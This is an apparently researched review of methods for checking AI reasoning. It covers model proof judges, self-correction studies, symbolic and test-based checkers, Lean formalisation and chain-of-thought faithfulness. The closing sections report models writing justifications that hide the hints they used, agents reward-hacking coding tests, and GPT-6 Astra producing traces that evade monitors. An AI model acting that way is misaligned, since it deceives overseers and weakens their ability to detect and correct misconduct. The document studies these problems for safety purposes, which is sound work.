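Changing the prompt could matter more than changing the model. One prompt gave minimal instructions, another used a rubric, and a third, called GIMO, required a strict check of every step. With GIMO, balanced accuracy fell for every model, with the largest drop, 27.3%, for GPT-5.2 at high effort. Most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but only because they also began to reject many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge checking step by step may object to a local oddity that the structure of the whole proof resolves.

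### Repeating the flaw or repairing it

Naik and colleagues examined how false accepts happened and found two patterns in all the models. In the first, the judge repeats the flawed argument in its own explanation and endorses it. GPT-OSS-120B did this with a proof that combined inequalities in an invalid way. In the second, the judge supplies what is missing. When another proof had an incomplete case analysis, the same model made up the missing justification and passed the proof as though it had included it. The judge's explanation can then be a good argument even though the proof under review is incomplete.

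A prompt called Proof Repair exploits the second pattern. It asks the judge to look for changes that would make the proof correct, and to reject the proof if it needs any.

To test whether small models were able to see these errors, the team took 140 flawed proofs and had GPT-5 Mini label the error in each, using the reference solution and marking scheme. They then had a coding agent, Claude Code, write and revise judging prompts so that at least one prompt would lead GPT-OSS-120B to the labelled error in as many proofs as possible. GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of the 140 errors with at least one of the final 12 prompts, but only 108 with the strictest prompt alone.

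This is good evidence that the ability exists in GPT-OSS-120B, but it is a weaker measure of performance than it looks. The search used the same 140 proofs, the team inspected only 15 of the labels, and Qwen3.5-35B found only 90 of the errors with the same prompts. Rejecting every proof that any prompt flags would also be unworkable, because individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs and all twelve together would reject more.

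### Twelve calls with a threshold of eight

A second search, aimed at balanced accuracy, produced an arrangement of 12 calls to the same model using eight prompts. A general grading prompt runs five times, and seven specialised ones run once each. In the specialised calls, the model compares what the proof shows with what the problem asked, checks that every theorem's conditions hold, and applies different standards to geometry and number theory, among other things. The system accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it.

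Five rejections are therefore enough to reject a proof. If all five runs of the general prompt reject it, the proof fails even if all seven specialised prompts accept it. A proof that the general prompt accepts every time can still fail if five of the specialised prompts reject it.

Naik and colleagues report that the arrangement improved all four small models on all three collections, by up to 9.1 points in balanced accuracy and 15.9 points in self-consistency. Their figures for Qwen3.5-35B on ProofBench show a slightly larger gain in balanced accuracy, from 75.5% to 85.2%, and a rise in self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The search had used only GPT-OSS-120B, so the improvement in the other models suggests that the prompts address weaknesses the models share. With the 12 calls, Qwen3.5-35B matched the large models on ProofArena and had higher balanced accuracy than they did on ProofBench.

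Much of the gain comes from varying the prompts. When Naik and colleagues ran the best single prompt 12 times and chose the most favourable threshold afterwards, it still did worse than the mixed set, because repeated calls with one prompt tend to make the same mistakes. One long prompt that merged all the instructions did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

The answer "no" to the title's question is fair for balanced accuracy but more doubtful for false accepts. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the 12 calls accepted 14% of the flawed proofs, while GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5%. GPT-OSS-120B's false-reject rate, also 14%, was the lowest of all. A pipeline that can generate another proof after a false reject would do better with GPT-5.2, if its operator can afford it.

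### Asking a model to reconsider

In the simplest form of self-checking, a model answers, is told to review its answer for problems, and then answers again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, calls this intrinsic self-correction because no person, program or other model provides feedback. The paper tested it on models of that time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

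| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2 (70B), school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Each GPT-4 and Llama-2 row is based on 200 questions, so GPT-4's first drop in mathematics amounts to eight fewer correct answers. The drops for Llama-2, and for GPT-3.5 on everyday knowledge, are far too large to be due to chance. Rewording the review instruction changed the size of the drops but did not produce a gain.

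A little arithmetic shows why a good model has so much to lose. If a share *a* of first answers is right, and the review corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, then

accuracy after review = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

The review raises accuracy only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects, *s* is the share of right answers it spoils, and *a* is the accuracy before the review. This threshold is about 1.6 for Llama-2 in mathematics and about 21 for GPT-4, which began with 191 right answers and nine wrong ones. If GPT-4 spoiled 5% of its right answers, it would lose more answers than it could gain by correcting all nine wrong ones.

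Huang and colleagues found that some earlier papers reporting large gains from self-correction had stopped the review as soon as the answer matched the known correct one, which makes *s* zero, so accuracy cannot fall. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy in mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. In another case, the first prompt was poor, and the review prompt supplied instructions that the first should have included. On a constrained writing task, a better first prompt scored 81.8, and the published review procedure then lowered the score to 75.1.

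Cost can also create an apparent gain. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each other's answers, they reached 83.0% after nine responses in all, but a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. (Huang and colleagues call this voting "self-consistency", a different use of the term from Naik and colleagues'.)

A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the wider literature. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the survey found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model produced successful self-correction, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. These results predate the widespread use of reasoning models, which write long traces and are trained with rewards for correct answers.

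### The same error under another name

The models may have failed because they could not recognise the errors at all, or because they could but did not do so in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by planting the same wrong answer or faulty solution either in the user's message, to which the model replies, or in the model's own turn, which the model then continues, with everything else kept the same. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but continues past it in its own turn, it had the knowledge to correct it.

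The table gives the average percentage of cases in which models without long reasoning reached the right answer despite the planted error. The last column gives the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error.

| Test | Error in the user's message | Same error in the model's turn | In the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School mathematics with planted errors | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
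| Harder mathematics with real model errors | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui calls the relative drop between the first two columns the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in the model's turn) / (success with it in the user's message)

For school mathematics, the averages in the table give a gap of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. The mean gap over all three tests and 14 open models was 64.5%. For two commercial models from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, the gaps were 52.5% and 41.4%.

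The 64.5% describes planted errors that the models were mostly able to recognise, so Tsui warns against using it as an estimate for deployed models. It is not the share of a model's own mistakes that remain after it checks its work. Real mistakes are harder for models to correct. When Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They missed the rest both in their own output and in the user's message, whether from lack of knowledge or for some other reason.

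That limits how much a developer can expect from the popular remedy of having the model review its answer in a new session, where the text no longer appears as its own. *Cross-Context Review* argues for this remedy, citing Tsui's result, but does not measure the gap itself. Tsui's figures suggest that relabelling alone would help small models catch perhaps one in ten of the errors they miss. Explicitly asking the model to look for errors might help it catch more, since Tsui's prompts did not do this.

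Other evidence suggests that changing the label does not fix a deeper problem. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as checkers of answers to questions about medical images. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how easy each generator's errors were to accept, the study found that the odds of a checker accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced that answer itself. A checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

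A checker may share the mistaken belief that led to the answer, and starting a new session would not remove that belief. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) offers some support for this. Its researchers gave a model wrong answers labeled "the candidate's answer". The model replaced 99% of the answers unrelated to the question and 93% of those that were easy to reject, but only 75% of the hard ones. Its verdicts depended on how plausible an answer was, and a model's own wrong answers are presumably among those it finds most plausible.

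### Why reasoning models differ

Tsui found little or no gap in reasoning models, and in some cases a negative one. The clearest comparison is within a single model, Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without extended thinking. When the planted error was in its own turn, the model recovered in 4.5% of cases without thinking and 89.4% with it.

Training data may explain the blind spot, because people who write example answers for models usually write finished ones, without false starts. In most of the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two sets of reasoning traces, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. On the school mathematics test, its success rate on errors in its own turn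 rose from about 2% to 36%.

Adding "Wait" needs no training and reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. However, these experiments did not test it under the conditions of a working pipeline. Every item contained an error, and Tsui placed the word directly after it. In a pipeline, the locations of errors are unknown, so "Wait" would have to be added to correct answers too. The experiments do not show how many of those the model would then abandon, which is what decided the outcome in Huang and colleagues' tests.

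### Checking during the reasoning and after it

Reasoning models often keep writing after they reach an answer, with remarks about checking it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and used a language model to find every point where a trace reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the passages between consecutive answers left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

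Tokens generated after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones. So readers have little extra reason to trust a trace because it ends by confirming its own result.

This result is compatible with Tsui's finding that reasoning models recover well from errors in their own text, because Kang and colleagues count only what happens after the first complete answer. If a model notices a slip halfway through a derivation and corrects it immediately, they count the correction as part of the first answer.

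In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied those earlier corrections by using Gemini models to divide 1,260 traces into small steps and label how the steps relate to one another. The traces covered competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics, and came from three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B) and two models without long reasoning. In a local check, the model questions a recent step in the middle of its reasoning, while in a global check it re-examines the solution after reaching an answer. The reasoning models averaged 19.1 local checks and 6.1 global checks per trace.

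The local checks appear useful. Where a later step explicitly contradicted or corrected an earlier one, the judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as valid. Of the replacements, 20% contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the original steps. However, many "corrections" replaced a step that the judge considered valid, and the judge rated about one in six replacements invalid. The labelling may explain part of this, because the judge saw only the earlier steps on which a given step depended, and the automatic labels for relations between steps matched the human ones only moderately well (an F1 of 0.65).

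Most of the errors that remain in these traces are harmless. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. This suggests that a step checker would often flag harmless errors.

The two sets of findings are compatible because they involve different types of model and checks at different stages. Huang and colleagues asked older models to review a finished answer. Tsui's 64.5% figure is more recent but comes from models without long reasoning, or with it switched off. Reasoning models have learned to catch mistakes while working towards an answer, but their reviews of finished answers remain weak in Kang and colleagues' data. None of these studies covers the strongest models of 2026, and the evidence on reasoning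 models comes largely from mathematics and science questions with known answers. The earlier result is not a reason to remove the reasoning that comes before an answer, but it is still a good reason not to rely on "check your work" as the last safeguard.

A model has more evidence for checking its answer when it can test that answer against something outside its own text. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, where they can run what they have written and read the result. The agents checked a complete first attempt in 99.5% of cases, and accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between that attempt and the final one. This is many times the gain that Kang and colleagues found from reflection alone, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. The agents still missed many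 of their errors and repaired only about half of those they detected.

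## Checking steps with code, algebra systems and proof assistants

An agent that runs its own commands still has to judge the results, but a pipeline can also use a program to decide whether a step is correct. Algebra systems, software tests and proof assistants apply fixed rules, so neither persuasive wording nor the generator's mistaken beliefs affect how they check a step. But they can check only what someone has put into a form they can process. In the parental-leave example, a program can confirm that 16 × 7 = 112, but not that the handbook is up to date.

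### Testing equations while the model is still writing

Mathematical reasoning already contains statements in checkable form, namely its equations. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, describe a system, built at the Technion in Israel and published in November 2026, that tests these equations as the text appears. It works as follows:

1. Each time a new piece of text arrives, a pattern-matching program picks out any equations that the model has just completed. It splits a chain such as *a* = *b* = *c* into two claims, *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*.
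2. Filters discard equations that probably do not assert an identity. These include definitions, such as *x* = *θ*/*A*, and equations with different variables on the two sides, such as *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0, which states a condition to solve.
3. SymPy, a computer algebra system, calculates both sides. If they contain variables, it substitutes sample numbers and compares the results, allowing for a small tolerance.
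4. If the two sides disagree, the system stops the model, deletes whatever follows the faulty step, adds a short correction and lets the model continue. It does this at most three times per question.

Suppose the model has to simplify (*x* + 3)² − 9 and writes:

(*x* + 3)² − 9 = *x*² + 9 − 9 = *x*²

The system splits this into two claims. The first fails because *x* = 2 gives 16 on the left and 4 on the right. The second, *x*² + 9 − 9 = *x*², is true and passes. The system keeps the faulty line so that the correction can refer to it. It then adds a remark, worded as if the model had written it, that starts "Wait, the line above is not correct" and states the two values. The remark does not include the right result, *x*² + 6*x*, so the model has to derive it.

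The choice of sample numbers matters. At *x* = 0, both sides of the false claim equal 0, so testing only that value would miss the error. A pass therefore shows only that the two sides agreed at the values the program tried, which is weaker than a proof.

Checking takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds per equation and runs on the CPU while the model continues generating on the GPU. Because errors are found so quickly, each model had fewer than 16 tokens deleted on average. Some earlier systems also check text during generation, but they call a language model, which takes computing power away from the generator. Others need no second model but work only on formal output. PICARD, for example, blocks words that would make a database query invalid.

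### Results on 2,700 problems

Elimelech and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 easy to intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a symbolic mathematics benchmark they had built. Three open models attempted each problem five times with the checker and five times without it.

| Model | Right without checker | Right with checker | Answers interrupted | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
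| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 points |

The gains of 1.4 to 5.6 points used 6 to 7% more tokens, mostly because the models redid work after a correction. To see where the gains came from, the team also ran the checker on the finished answers from the runs without corrections, then compared accuracy with and without corrections separately for flagged and unflagged answers. Accuracy among the unflagged answers did not change measurably.

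With the checker, Qwen3-30B gave about 15% fewer wrong answers, and the number of problems it solved on all five attempts rose from 796 to 958. Most of its gain came from problems it had previously solved on only some attempts. This makes sense, since the checker adds no knowledge and can only help a model carry out a method it already has. The result for Qwen3-4B is much weaker, with a gain not far outside the reported uncertainty and 255 problems solved on all five attempts, up from 254.

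It is unclear how much the two numbers in the correction contribute. Elimelech and colleagues compared their system only with uninterrupted generation, and Tsui had found that adding just the word "Wait" after an error leads many models to correct it, so some of the gain may come from the interruption itself. Still, the checker determines where to put the word, a problem Tsui's experiments left open.

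A flag from this checker also doesn't reliably indicate that the final answer is wrong. The checker found a failed equation in more than half of Qwen3-30B's uncorrected answers, but only 37.6% of those answers were wrong. Since it flagged at most 72% of any model's wrong answers, at least a quarter of all Qwen3-30B's answers must have contained a failed equation and still ended correctly. In some of these, the model presumably corrected the error later. In others, the flag was probably a false reject. For instance, the equation *x*² = 2*x* + 3 has the same variable on both sides, so the filters would let it through, and it fails at almost every sample value even when the model has correctly set it up to be solved. A false reject does little harm here because the model can carry on.

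### Errors that never appear as equations

The checker flagged nothing in 28% to 78% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. It tests each equation without the problem or the rest of the solution, so it misses correct calculations that answer the wrong question. It also misses strategies that cannot succeed, false premises followed by sound algebra, and any mistake that the model expresses in words.

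More kinds of reasoning can be checked when a model chooses the checks. In *AMTFV* (2026), model agents examine a candidate answer and send parts that need exact work, such as counting cases or solving constraints, to mathematical tools. If an answer fails but the model keeps it after trying to revise it, another agent revises the checks, for example to cover all the cases instead of only some. The calculations are as reliable as before, but the choice of what to calculate again depends on a model's judgement.

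### Running programs against tests

If the generator's output is itself a program, the obvious check is to run it. A test supplies an input and compares the result with the one expected. This catches a crash or a wrong output with no need for anyone to read the code, but only for the inputs tried. If a faulty program gives wrong results on a share *e* of possible inputs, the chance that it passes *n* tests chosen at random is

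(1 − *e*)ⁿ

A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 100 random tests about 37% of the time. But developers do not choose tests at random. They may test one function many times and never test another, and more tests of the first will not reveal a fault in the second.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) documents an incomplete patch that passed every test for its task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which models repair reported problems in open-source software. The benchmark accepts a repair if it passes the tests written by the project's developers. The task concerned Django, a framework for building websites. The patch changed escape(), a function that replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages, but omitted a necessary change further along. Another function, urlize(), which turns web addresses in a text into links, depends on the form of escape()'s output. The tests missed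 the problem because they checked only the output of escape() and never ran urlize(). *Probe to Generate* cites several studies that found incorrect behaviour in a substantial fraction of the patches accepted on this benchmark.

Several groups have tried to strengthen the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) first finds the code that a repair affects and generates tests that run it. It then creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes new tests to reject them. The second stage is useful because a test can run the right code and still check too little of what it does. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) instead generates tests on which a model's patch and the developers' patch behave differently.

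Both methods use a known correct patch, which benchmarks have but deployed pipelines usually lack. They must also avoid rejecting a correct patch because it differs from the developers' version. If the generator writes the tests as well as the program, the same misreading of the request may affect both, and the program will pass despite the error.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Tests check a program on only some inputs, whereas a proof can cover every case. A proof assistant is software for writing proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Most recent AI work with proof assistants uses Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program that users have to trust, checks that every inference follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. Because the kernel checks the whole proof, it does not matter whether a mathematician or an unreliable model wrote it.

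Lean avoids a weakness of the model judges in the previous section, which sometimes supplied a missing argument and then passed the proof. If a step is missing, Lean reports an error unless the gap is marked with the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept it. A pipeline therefore has to reject any file that relies on "sorry". It must also reject added axioms, since a model could otherwise assume what it had to prove.

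Most of the remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't capture the intended claim. As *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes, software engineers have long known that a formal proof guarantees correctness only relative to a specification. The developers of seL4, an operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness, had to revise its specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended.

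### When the formal statement is wrong

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses a standard theorem as its example: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded.) For a function *f* on a set *K*, the conclusion is

∃ *x* ∈ *K* such that ∀ *y* ∈ *K*, *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)

In words, some point *x* has a value at least as high as that of every other point. Now suppose that a translator reverses the order:

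∀ *y* ∈ *K*, ∃ *x* ∈ *K* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)

This means only that for each point *y* there is a point *x* with a value at least as high, which is always true because *x* can be *y* itself. Lean would accept a short proof of it, and a careless reader could mistake that for a proof of the theorem. A faithful version also has to require that *K* is not empty. The English sentence leaves this condition out, so even a word-for-word translation would be wrong.

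*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes five cruder failures that appeared one after another during the development of an automatic translator, each getting past the safeguard added against the one before. At first, Lean accepted an empty file. Then the translator defined "congruent number", a term from number theory, as "True", which compiles but has no mathematical content. Next it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem. After that, the program missed a "sorry" because it looked for it in the wrong place. In the last case, the file correctly stated one direction of a two-way theorem but omitted the other.

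Errors of this kind are still common in automatic translation. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of the statements a leading translator produced from graduate-level analysis had changed in meaning. The share of misleading Lean proofs could be lower, because some of the altered statements are false and therefore unprovable. The altered statements that are weaker but still provable are the dangerous ones. Once such a statement enters a shared library, other proofs can build on it.

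Many translations fail to compile, before their meaning can be checked. *MathAdv* (2026) describes unaided language models as highly unreliable at writing Lean statements that compile. Its procedure returns Lean's error messages to the translating model until the statement compiles. A second model and a human expert then compare the statement's meaning with the original, and another expert makes a final check.

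Fully automatic systems replace those experts with models. *FaithSieve* (2026) turns individual proof steps into Lean statements and has a model score how well each statement preserves the objects, the direction of the inference and the role of each assumption. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) uses separate model judges for the statement and the proof, and neither judge sees the other's part. Lean checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement. *MathForm* (2026) uses the same prompt to select its data, reward its translator during training and evaluate the result. A translator trained this way may learn to exploit the prompt's weaknesses, and evaluating it with the same prompt would not reveal this.

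Simple programs can find some bad statements without a model. A vacuity check looks for contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows, and a counterexample search looks for values that make the statement false. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* uses both, but says that finding many defects still requires understanding what the statement was supposed to mean.

### A correct formal proof of a faulty argument

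Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 for *x* ≥ −1

The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of it, based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of the correct (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, and the proof compiled. Someone who saw only the successful check might conclude that the original argument was sound. The Technion method could have caught the error if the text had set the polynomial equal to the false factorisation, because at *x* = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1.

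Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to how such translation usually works. The model revises its formal proof until Lean accepts it, and nothing checks whether the reasoning still matches the source. If the source is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different proof.

They found similar mismatches in a much more important case, the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September 2026 with a written paper and a Lean proof. The problem is a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and therefore proves less. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different argument from the paper's and reaches a different bound.

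None of this shows that the result is false, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The Lean proof can therefore support the theorem without supporting every lemma in the paper, so a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper still has to check it.

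Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder than the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This limits what a single method can guarantee for all texts, but it doesn't show how often translation fails on ordinary theorems. Measurements such as the 19% above are more useful for that.

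### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

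A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A faithful Lean version of that argument would not have compiled. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen manuscripts, with changes that included repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer assumptions.

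These seventeen cases are a poor guide to the overall error rate because they are only the ones found within a day, and some of the revisions may have been minor. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the majority of the results, which have no Lean proof. The lack of a Lean proof is not evidence that a result is false, but it means that readers have to check a long argument by hand, and there are hundreds of these. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. For an earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI had helped to formalise the proofs and accepted responsibility for their correctness.

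If a theorem has a Lean proof, a mathematician can compare the formal statement and the definitions it uses with the theorem in the manuscript, instead of checking every inference. If they match, the theorem is true, even if the written argument contains a mistake.

Lean cannot check whether a result is new or important. Scientific American reports that an earlier result from OpenAI's Astra model was less original than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification in Lean.

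## Deciding how far the written reasoning can be trusted

A mathematician can use a valid proof without knowing how its author found it. Most reasoning that language models write is harder to judge on its own, because it includes only some of the relevant considerations. A model can therefore write a sound argument for an answer it reached in a different way.

Suppose a manager asks a model to choose between two suppliers and mentions that the director likes the first. The model recommends the first, and its trace gives the lower price as the reason. If the manager had said the director liked the second, the model would have recommended that one, and its trace would have given faster delivery as the reason. A step checker would pass both traces, since every statement in them is true and relevant, but the director's preference decided the answer and appears in neither trace.

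Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A step checker can establish that the reasoning is valid, but not that it is faithful. Faithful reasoning can also be invalid. For example, the wrong steps that Advani found in the reasoning for many right answers may accurately record poor reasoning.

For a calculation, validity is usually enough. Faithfulness matters when someone needs to know what would have changed the answer, or what an agent was trying to do.

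### Planting hints and altering traces

The usual test of faithfulness plants an influence and measures its effect. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention it. The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = (traces that mention the hint) / (answers that the hint changed)

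Some answers would have changed by chance anyway. In those cases there is nothing for the trace to mention, so a careful test has to include an estimate of how often they occur.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) lists two early studies from 2023, both on models without long reasoning. Turpin and colleagues biased models through the position of the options in multiple-choice questions, and summed up the result in their title, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Lanham and colleagues altered the written reasoning. In tests of this kind, researchers cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer at once, or insert a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same wherever they cut, the model did not need the missing text. The missing text may still be true, since the later steps may only confirm a result the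 model already had.

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran the hint test on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time when it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning the hints. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models writing that they saw no hint in the question while demonstrably using it.

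These rates do not carry over to other models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 questions with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and information about the grader. Young concluded that faithfulness varies with a model's architecture, its training and the type of hint.

The hint test may also be too strict. Exame reports a July 2026 paper by Zaman and Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. In the supplier example, the director's preference might have led the model to look at prices first, and price might then have determined its choice. The trace would be a fair record of the later reasoning, but the manager would still want to know about the preference.

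### Reading traces for misconduct

Even an incomplete trace can reveal what an agent is planning. An agent told to make a program pass its tests may write code that produces the expected results without doing the work, a form of cheating that researchers call reward hacking. The agent will seldom mention this in its final report, but its trace may contain the plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers reward a model's outputs during training, so the model learns to keep signs of misconduct out of its outputs, but not necessarily out of its trace. A trace monitor is an automated system that reads the trace and flags suspicious cases for the developer to block, replace with a safer action or examine further.

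In 2025, researchers had one model read the reasoning traces of another that was writing code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the monitor caught substantially more cheating from the traces than from the actions alone, even though it was weaker than the model it monitored.

OpenAI found the same advantage in the tests it ran for GPT-6 Astra. They compare monitors that see only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Some tests ask whether the monitor can tell that a planted hint influenced the answer, some ask which steps the model took, and others ask whether the model cheated or showed some other measurable behaviour. The score, called g-mean², combines two rates. In its basic form it is

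g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of innocent cases passed)

A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25. On average across the tests, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that could see only actions, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor.

Written reasoning looks less trustworthy in hint tests than in tests of cheating, probably because the tasks differ. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* describes multiple-choice bias and decisions on hiring or loans as "implicit", and cheating or sabotage by agents as "explicit". A hint can change an answer without any written step, but rigging a test usually takes some planning, and if the model needs to write the plan down, the monitor has a chance to catch it.

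A better monitor cannot make up for an uninformative trace. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models with flawed rewards that encouraged cheating, then used GPT-5.6 Luna to monitor them. Replacing a weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with Luna raised the two reported scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. With Luna, the highest g-mean² for any model and task was 0.34. On coding tasks, the monitor succeeded when the trace contained a draft of the solution, but some models had reduced their reasoning to short, uninformative phrases.

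Reading the trace can even make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra for violations. It missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Because the monitor came from the same family in both conditions, shared blind spots would explain the increase only if the monitor was especially likely to accept reasoning like its own. The institute had little chance to test this because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process full traces only with OpenAI's models.

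### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its trace and better able to control what the trace contained. Six months earlier, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI had described the lack of such control in the models of the time as reassuring.

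Most of the decline came from shorter traces, some empty or nearly empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, much of the gap closed. It remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions where researchers had planted a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", much like the supplier example. But Astra's final answers to these health questions cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra.

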